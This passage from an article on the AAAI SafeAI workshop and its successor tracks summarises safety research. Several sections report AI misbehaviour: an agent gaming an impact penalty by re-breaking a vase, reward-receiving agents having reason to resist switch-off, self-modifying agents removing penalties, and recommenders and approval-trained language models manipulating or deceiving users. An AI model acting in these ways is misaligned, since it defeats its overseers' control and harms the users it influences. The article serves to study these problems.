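| 2 | Broken | On a table, penalty 1 | On the belt, penalty 1 |
| 3 to 5 | Broken | On a table, penalty 3 | Broken, no penalty |
| Total | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The agent scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting its points and then putting the vase back to be smashed. Changing the weight λ does not fix this. Keeping the vase safe after the rescue earns 10 − 5λ and putting it back earns 10 − 2λ, so putting it back wins at any positive weight up to 5. Above 5, the agent does better to leave the vase alone from the start.

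A different baseline, called *stepwise*, fixes this case by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the previous step. Once the vase is on the table, doing nothing leaves it there, so the total penalty is 1 point for keeping it safe and 2 for putting it back. But this baseline also removes the incentive to undo real damage. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping may let in a wind that knocks over a vase. If the penalty includes such delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing the door again.

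Another group had proposed keeping the original baseline and continuing to reward the agent as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues objected that these rewards might outweigh new side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggested instead using a causal model, so that the agent could undo the steps it took to complete the task, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of completing it, such as the vase being unbroken.

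Doing nothing can be dangerous. A car on a motorway will crash if no one steers it, so "no action" is a poor safety baseline there. Where small causes have large effects, as in the weather, almost any action takes the world far from the baseline, so an agent heavily penalised for departing from it will stand still.

Choosing the deviation measure is a deeper problem. Researchers had proposed measuring how many states the agent can no longer reach, or how far its ability to pursue other goals has changed, so that breaking a vase incurs a larger penalty than moving it. But a measure of size alone ignores whether a change is good or bad. A chemical plant controller penalised for each tonne of waste will release one tonne of poison rather than three tonnes of oxygen. To prevent that, the designer has to specify which changes matter, but the penalty was meant to make that unnecessary. Tuning λ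 is also risky. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent begins to act, but a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Lindner and colleagues therefore also suggested that the agent treat a large penalty as a signal to ask the designer.

They ran no experiments, but a 2020 SafeAI poster by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced SafeLife, a testbed for studying side effects. Its puzzles are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. An agent that disturbs one cell can set off changes far away, so side effects are easy to cause and can be counted. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh used SafeLife for a 2021 poster that studied side effects together with other indicators of an agent's behaviour.

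### Agents that can change themselves

An agent that can change its own program could remove a penalty for side effects. The usual reply is that a rational agent would not want to, since a successor with other goals would serve its present goals badly. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent. At SafeAI 2021, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak presented *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), which examines what happens when the agent is only nearly perfectly rational.

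At each time step in the model, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the policy, or decision rule, that will determine its next action. It receives between 0 and 1 units of utility per step and discounts future utility by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a unit in the next step counts as 0.9 now, and the agent's total discounted utility can be at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

The agent may have one of four imperfections, each limited in size by a small number ε. The table gives the greatest loss each allows from step *t* onwards, with example values for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The values cannot be used to rank the imperfections, because ε measures something different in each row.

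| Imperfection | Greatest loss | Worked value |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but at most 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1; 1 by step 45; all 10 by step 67 |
| Its utility function is off by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Its predicted probabilities are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at any step |
| It discounts the future too heavily | Depends on the two discount factors | Does not grow with time |

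Performance can collapse only if the agent chooses imperfectly. An agent with slightly wrong goals or beliefs still chooses perfectly given those goals and beliefs, so it never picks a successor that it considers worse, and its error doesn't grow. An agent that chooses imperfectly can pick a bad successor and count this as a tiny mistake. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of δ that begins at step *t* counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent is allowed a total error of ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with *t*. Heavier discounting makes it grow faster. With γ at 0.99, the agent would need more than 900 steps to lose everything.

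The whole collapse is a loss of at most ε as the agent measures it at the start, so anyone who truly cares that little about the future has no reason to object. Tětek and colleagues answered that designers usually discount the future because planning far ahead takes too much computing, but still want the system to work well later on.

The result also describes the worst case, not a typical one. The agent can change itself completely at any time, nobody can correct it, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes the changes. The theorem requires nearly optimal choices only at the outset, not from the agent's successors. Large errors might be rare in a real system, or an operator might notice the decline at step 20. The authors accepted that deterioration could be much slower than their formula allows, and called for models with random errors and human correction. Still, the theorem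 shows that an agent very close to rational is not necessarily almost as safe to leave alone as a perfect one.

### Systems that change what people want

People can correct an AI system less reliably if it can change their preferences or behaviour. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from Stuart Russell's remark that a recommendation algorithm can learn to alter its user's mind to increase its own reward.

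They distinguished *stated preferences*, which people report when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from what people do. Both have weaknesses, since people act inconsistently and their surroundings affect what they do. Designers openly try to change behaviour, for example by nudging, which means arranging options to encourage one choice without removing the others. Far fewer acknowledge that this also changes preferences. People's past behaviour shapes what they like, so a service that steers their behaviour to suit their tastes also changes those tastes.

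Ashton and Franklin described several ways this happens. A recommender shows popular items more often, which makes them even more popular, and the data for its next round of training then reflects its own influence. People also come to like what they see often. In a 2012 experiment, researchers secretly altered participants' recorded preferences, and many participants then changed their views to match the false record. Together these effects push users towards the same narrow range of material and make them easier to predict, which benefits the service's owner even if nobody planned it.

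Suppose a video service correctly predicts 60 per cent of a viewer's choices in January and 90 per cent in December. Ashton and Franklin pointed out that the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in a way that suits its objective. The record of clicks could look the same in all three cases. The problem extends beyond recommenders to a well-known plan for alignment, in which machines infer human preferences from human behaviour and then satisfy them. A machine that influences that behaviour can improve its score by changing the evidence it learns from.

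Every environment influences people, as Ashton and Franklin recognised, so there is no untouched set of preferences to return to. A designer could still compare users with what they would have wanted without the system, but would have to choose a baseline, as with impact penalties, and defend the choice.

The two authors soon continued this work. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, called for joint research across disciplines and described preference change as a negative externality of changing behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discussed where acceptable persuasion and nudging become manipulation or coercion.

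Later experiments turned from recommenders to language models. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported that models trained to win approval from users learned to deceive and manipulate them. One model planned to present a harmful habit as a necessary evil and leave out the drawbacks. Kachra, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model behaved manipulatively when prompted to, and could change what participants believed and did. Such studies can detect influence that a service's ordinary records would not show, but only in the conversations the researchers set up.

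### Have the tests covered the network?

Safety engineers also needed a way to know when they had tested a neural network enough. For ordinary software they use *coverage*, the share of a program's structure that the tests have exercised. In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) asked whether coverage could serve the same purpose for neural networks. Both worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

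In requirements-based testing, engineers write tests from the list of things the software must do, run them, and record which parts of the code they used. The simplest measure counts statements. A stricter one counts branches, the alternative paths after each decision, and the strictest in common use in aviation checks that every condition in a decision can change its outcome independently. Suppose a train's braking program has a special rule for wet rails, and all the tests pass without ever using it. There are three possible explanations:

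- The rule is right, but somebody forgot to list wet rails among the requirements.
- The requirements are complete, and the program contains code that it should not have.
- Both are right, and the engineers still need to write a test for wet rails.

Each explanation shows the engineers what to look for. Full coverage and passing tests together give some confidence that the requirements describe everything the program does, but full coverage does not prove that the program is free of errors.

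Counting lines of code is no use for a typical network, because a single image can pass through all of its arithmetic. Researchers therefore counted how many of the network's neurons, its small computing units, were activated by the tests. Later measures were based on patterns within a layer, and then on how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. Ashmore, who had doubts about coverage, had himself helped to develop some of the later measures with the SafeAI organiser Xiaowei Huang (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*).

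Ashmore and Banks found that none of the conditions that make coverage informative in ordinary software holds for neural networks. Engineers train networks for open-ended problems, such as recognising pedestrians, because they have no complete list of requirements. They also cannot break the task into pieces small enough to code directly. The connection between a neuron's activation and what the network does is indirect and poorly understood, so finding an unused neuron does not help anyone identify a missing requirement, such as a forgotten rule for wet rails. Chips built to run networks fast may not give access to individual activations.

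Banks and Ashmore saw partial substitutes in other techniques, such as proofs that small changes to an image cannot alter the answer, searches for backdoors, and a more disciplined approach to requirements. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, at SafeAI 2019, they had argued that the training data contain the requirements, and had set out nine areas in which engineers need confidence in the data.

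Ashmore and Banks suggested that neuron coverage could still be useful. Engineers could use it to decide whether to collect more training data, to compare how the network processes the training data and an independent test set, and to generate new examples unlike the old ones. If two networks perform equally well, they could choose the one with better coverage. They could also record typical activation patterns and raise an alarm when the network produces unfamiliar ones in service. The paper did not compare these uses with other methods.

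In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues had already questioned the common assumption that raising neuron coverage improves a set of tests. Other experiments have found no clear correlation between neuron coverage and robustness to attack. These findings support the refusal to treat coverage as proof of safety, but weaken the suggestion that a better covered network is the better choice. SafeAI returned to the question in 2022 with a keynote by Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia on judging tests by the kind of data a network should expect.

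### EnnCore and Confiance.ai

Companies already wanted to put such networks into cars and aircraft. At SafeAI 2021 Juliette Mattioli of the electronics and defence company Thales and Rodolphe Gelin of Renault gave an invited talk on methods and tools for trusted AI, which they called an urgent challenge for industry. In 2022 Gelin, Bertrand Braunschweig of the research institute IRT SystemX and François Terrier of CEA LIST chaired a special session on Confiance.ai, a French industrial programme. In the report by Aha and colleagues, the workshop's organisers described the programme as Europe's largest initiative for developing a software platform for trustworthy AI engineering. The three chairs also contributed "The wall of safety for AI", a paper on the programme's approaches.

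The other special session, chaired by Lucas Cordeiro of the University of Manchester, presented EnnCore, a publicly funded British project that aims to guarantee the safety, transparency and robustness of systems built on neural networks. Each special session lasted 90 minutes, longer than any session of reviewed papers. Both projects had close links to the organisers, since Huang wrote the EnnCore paper with ten others and Pedroza was a colleague of Terrier's.

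## The 2023 edition and safety research at AAAI since

SafeAI's fifth edition took place in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023, and participants met in person for the first time in three years. The organisers spread 28 papers over nine sessions and gave each short paper five minutes. Pedroza and colleagues also list two panels and two invited talks. On one panel, Stuart Russell and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley discussed artificial general intelligence and alignment with Song-Chun Zhu, who works at two Beijing universities and the research institute BIGAI. The other panel, with speakers from Thales, Valeo and CEA, returned to the Confiance.ai programme. In the invited talks, Martin Rothfelder of Siemens spoke about safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains, and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Oxford spoke about cooperative AI, the study of how agents with different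 interests can avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them.

The table sorts the titles in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2023* into the same strands as before.

| Strand | Full papers | Short papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Robustness | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Alignment | 2 | – | 2 |
| Other | – | 3 | 3 |
| All | 17 | 11 | 28 |

Robustness had the most papers overall for the first time, though only narrowly. Two of them, on detecting drift and unfamiliar inputs, could equally count as monitoring, which would put safety engineering ahead. The decline in alignment papers is clearer, from seven in 2019 to two in 2023, the year a whole panel was devoted to the topic. Both 2023 papers were about learning reward functions, and Russell co-wrote one.

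### Why a teacher's mistakes can help

Designers who cannot write down a reward function can show people pairs of examples of a system's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and infer the function from the answers. This usually takes many people, but the standard algorithms treat the answers as if they came from one person. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied whether a learning program could do better by choosing whom to ask.

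They used a common model of human choice. The probability that a teacher prefers item *i* to item *j* is

P(i ≻ j; β) = exp(βR(i)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

where R is the reward of an item and β is the teacher's rationality. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(i) − R(j)))), so only the gap in reward matters. A teacher with a β of zero chooses at random. The higher β is, the more reliably the teacher picks the better item.

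Suppose the program is comparing restaurants A and B. The table shows how often three teachers would choose A in 100 comparisons. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Teacher | B is better by 0.5 | A is better by 0.5 | A is better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 10, almost never wrong | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| β = 1, often wrong on close calls | 38 | 62 | 88 |
| β = 0.1, close to guessing | 49 | 51 | 55 |

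If the program does not yet know which restaurant is better, it should ask the first teacher, whose answer is almost always right. Once it knows that A is better, it can learn little more from this teacher, who chooses A 99 times out of 100 if the gap is small and 100 times if it is large. The second teacher chooses A 62 times if the gap is small and 88 times if it is large, so a few dozen answers would probably show which gap it is. The third makes so many mistakes that the program would learn very little from the answers.

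Barnett and colleagues' algorithm draws a random pair of items and calculates, for each teacher, how accurate its reward estimate is likely to be after that teacher answers. It asks the teacher with the best expected result, updates the estimate by Bayes' theorem, and repeats with a new pair. Barnett and colleagues proved that the estimate converges on the true reward if every β is positive and finite, because each answer is then, on average, evidence against any wrong estimate. If β is zero, the answers are random and provide no such evidence, and if β is infinite, the teacher is never wrong and its answers show only which item is better.

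They tested the method on simulated diners. Each restaurant had scores for cleanliness and spiciness and a yes or no for vegan food, and the program had to learn the weight of each feature. It could choose among 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4, and asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. This method gave smaller errors than always asking the most rational teacher, picking one at random, or always using a β of 1. The program tended to choose highly rational teachers at first and less rational ones later.

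Part of this gain may have no practical value. A perfect teacher who compares enough different restaurants still reveals how much cleanliness matters relative to spice, and only the overall scale of the weights remains unknown. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of restaurants unchanged, but Barnett and colleagues measured errors in the weights themselves, so learning the scale also counted as an improvement.

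The program also has to know each teacher's β beforehand. A teacher with a β of 1 who faces a gap of 2 makes exactly as many mistakes as one with a β of 2 who faces a gap of 1, so the answers alone don't show whether a teacher is careless or the options are close in value. The authors acknowledged this limitation and added that real people have systematic biases and different tastes, whereas their model would treat a diner who dislikes spicy food as making errors. Freedman returned to the choice of teachers in *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023).

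### Updating a model without starting the safety case again

Barnett and colleagues dealt with a system that is still learning what to do. Learning poses a different problem for safety engineers, because their evidence applies to a model that has finished training. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues considered what should happen to an assurance case when a developer retrains a model that is already in use. All four authors worked at the University of York, where they had developed AMLAS, a method for building such cases in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

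Their argument has five steps:

1. An assurance case supports one trained model, and depends on assumptions about where and how people will use it.
2. Those assumptions can fail, or better data can become available, so developers will want to retrain the model.
3. Retraining produces a new model. Nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the data will affect it, so the old case may no longer hold.
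4. Current practice is to repeat the entire assurance process, which is slow and expensive even when the change is small.
5. Developers already save effort by *transfer learning*, in which they keep most layers of a network fixed and retrain the rest. Engineers should likewise be able to keep part of the assurance case and redo the rest.

Picardi and colleagues turned this into a process with three stages. During initial development, engineers build the assurance case and use its assumptions to decide what to monitor. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, they need a monitor that detects non-adult voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how much of the case it affects and choose a response. They might restrict the recogniser to adults and narrow the case accordingly, without retraining. Otherwise they move to redevelopment, where they could add recordings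 of children, retrain some layers, and update the case and the monitors.

Another of their examples shows why a case can fail even though the model has not changed. An object classifier is right 87 per cent of the time and meets a certain kind of object once every ten hours. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it misclassifies that object about once every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every hour, the classifier gets it wrong about once every eight hours, and a risk that the engineers had accepted may no longer be acceptable. A monitor that counts how often the object appears would detect the change.

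Monitoring is harder when nobody knows the right answer, so the paper suggested indirect checks. A car that reads a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway has probably misread something. A pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames suggests a sensing fault. Frequent emergency stops are a warning even if no single stop was a mistake.

The fifth step is the weakest. Fixed layers feed into retrained ones, so the recogniser may treat adult voices differently after its developers add children's. Evidence from the old tests therefore no longer applies, and engineers would have to run them again. They could more safely keep their evidence on how they collected and labelled the adult recordings, because retraining does not alter it. The process is therefore likely to save more work on data than on verification. Picardi and colleagues did not yet have a method for assuring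 part of a model, or guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict use instead. They also did not try the process on a real system. The York group has kept working on the wider subject, and published *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) in an engineering journal.

### Tracing incidents to their causes

Aviation engineers can learn from accidents because their industry has long had mandatory reporting, with findings on the causes. AI had no equivalent, and outsiders mostly had to rely on the press. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor proposed a way to infer likely technical causes from press reports. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and failure. Their scheme, GMF, labels each incident by the system's *goal*,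 its *methods* and its technical *failures*.

The paper uses incident 72 as its example. In October 2017 a construction worker in the West Bank posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake, and Facebook apologised. An annotator would label the incident as follows:

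1. *Find the goal.* The reports make it plain that the system's goal was translation.
2. *Look up similar incidents.* The database holds others about translation, including one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. *Ask what experts know.* Translation systems do worse in languages and dialects with little training data, and they pick up biases from their data.
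4. *Label the methods.* One report mentioned that Facebook had moved to neural networks. The annotator adds "distributional learning", which means learning what words mean from the words around them.
5. *Search again*, this time for incidents that involved the same methods.
6. *Label the failures.* The example ends with "limited training data" and "distributional bias".

Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passage that supports it, and can explain their reasoning in a comment. The distinction matters because there is less public evidence at each step. Anyone can see that the software was meant to translate, but only Facebook could check whether too little Arabic data caused the error.

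In a first round, Pittaras and McGregor labelled 41 incidents, about 12 per cent of the database. Just over half the labels were only "potential". On average, each incident had 1.2 labels for goals, 2.4 for methods and 3.8 for failures, so annotators gave the most labels to failures, the category they could observe least. A long list of failures may mean that several causes combined in one incident, but it may also mean that annotators could not rule any out.

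Using earlier incidents can spread labeling errors. If annotators have attributed two translation failures to biased data, the next annotator will find those labels and may repeat them, making the pattern look stronger than the evidence supports. Others can catch such errors if they read the supporting passages and comments.

Outside the workshop, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page offers the scheme as a filter for searching incidents and refers readers to the SafeAI paper for details. The most frequent "known" failure is poor generalisation, with 68 incidents, followed by unsafe exposure or access, with 47. The most frequent known goal is autonomous driving, with 37. These figures depend on what journalists report and which incidents volunteers have labelled, so they do not measure how common each failure is in practice.

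### What happened to the series

AAAI's report on the 2024 workshop programme lists 35 workshops, and SafeAI is not among them. That year's programme included workshops on responsible language models, privacy and explainable reinforcement learning, but none devoted to safety engineering.

The evidence for later years is less direct. In January 2026 the series website, SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still carried the call for papers for the Washington meeting, with deadlines in November 2022. Its front page gave no indication that the series had ended. It still listed the speakers as to be announced, so the organisers had evidently stopped updating it before the 2023 meeting, which makes it weaker evidence than the 2024 programme. Other workshops have also used the name SafeAI, so a later paper from "SafeAI" may not belong to this series.

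In August 2023, six months after SafeAI, a workshop in Macau combined that year's edition of AISafety, SafeAI's sister workshop at IJCAI, with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. All eight SafeAI organisers edited the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*, along with Espinoza and five others. Pedroza was still first editor but had by then moved from CEA LIST to the engineering software company ANSYS. AISafety accepted the same three types of submission as SafeAI and also used single-blind review.

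Competition from AAAI itself is another possible explanation. In 2023 the conference opened a special track for safety papers, which offered authors a place in the main proceedings. But SafeAI's last known edition, held that year, received only five fewer submissions than the 2022 edition, so the track had not yet caused a large drop.

### From a safety track to an alignment track

A special track is part of the main conference, with its own subject and chairs. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* covered safe learning and control, measuring uncertainty, detecting anomalies, formal methods, checking systems while they run, and safe interaction between people and machines. Authors followed the conference's usual submission procedure. The chairs expected papers to make a fundamental contribution and to apply to the complexity of the real world.

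For 2024, AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI* kept the earlier topics and added transparency, fairness and the problems of generative AI, such as made-up facts, toxic output, leaked information and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads). Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras joined the three original chairs.

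In 2025 an alignment track took its place. AAAI invited papers that year only for the main track and for special tracks on alignment and social impact, though the submission limits in its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* still referred to the older track, apparently by oversight. The call covered eight areas: value alignment and reward modelling, scalable oversight, robustness and security, interpretability, governance, superintelligence, evaluation, and participation by people affected by AI. AAAI wanted to give these problems the same standing as research on capabilities.

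The track also has its own review criteria: whether a paper addresses a problem central to safe and aligned AI, engages with the alignment literature, offers a new method or analysis, and has an evaluation good enough to show that the approach is useful. Authors have to choose between this track and the main one because AAAI does not transfer papers between them. Nobody may submit more than ten papers to the main and special tracks combined.

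The chairs in 2025 were Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT, Cem Anil and Joe Benton of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a paper on attacking learning agents for SafeAI 2023. AAAI (2025) kept the same topics and criteria for the 2026 conference, and the alignment track is running again for 2027.

### What each field can submit

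In the autumn of 2022, alignment researchers and assurance engineers could both submit to SafeAI, which allowed up to nine pages for full papers and seven for position papers. They could also submit to the new safety track if their work fitted it.

AAAI's alignment track now gives alignment researchers a better option than the workshop. The paper by Barnett and colleagues would fall under the track's first topic. It discusses earlier work on learning from human feedback, presents a new algorithm and a proof, and compares the algorithm with alternatives. Barnett and colleagues would have to wait longer for a decision. For the 2027 conference, AAAI set the deadline for full papers at 21 August 2026 and promised decisions on 30 November, more than fourteen weeks later. If accepted, the paper would appear in the proceedings of a major conference.

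Picardi and colleagues would have a harder time. Their paper is about safety, but it draws on the literature of safety cases rather than alignment and describes a process that nobody had yet tested, so it could fail two of the four criteria. It might not have suited even the earlier safety track, whose listed topics did not include assurance cases, standards or certification. Pittaras and McGregor would fall in between, since incident analysis could count as evaluation or governance, but their work was also at an early stage.

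An assurance engineer can still submit to AAAI's main track or to any workshop with a suitable theme. Papers for the 2027 workshops were due on 20 November 2026, and AAAI scheduled the meetings for 22 and 23 February. The closest match in subject is a separate AAAI event, *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts*, held in Arlington, Virginia, from 5 to 7 November 2026. It invited work on evidence, metrics and bounds for qualities such as reliability, robustness and security, both in single components and in the larger systems of people and machines around them. Goel (2026), in *Call for Contributions*, gave a deadline of 1 September and promised decisions two weeks later, which is faster than SafeAI ever was. But the symposium meets three months before the main conference, and on a different continent from the 2026 conference in Singapore, so engineers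 who present there are less likely to meet the researchers in the alignment track.
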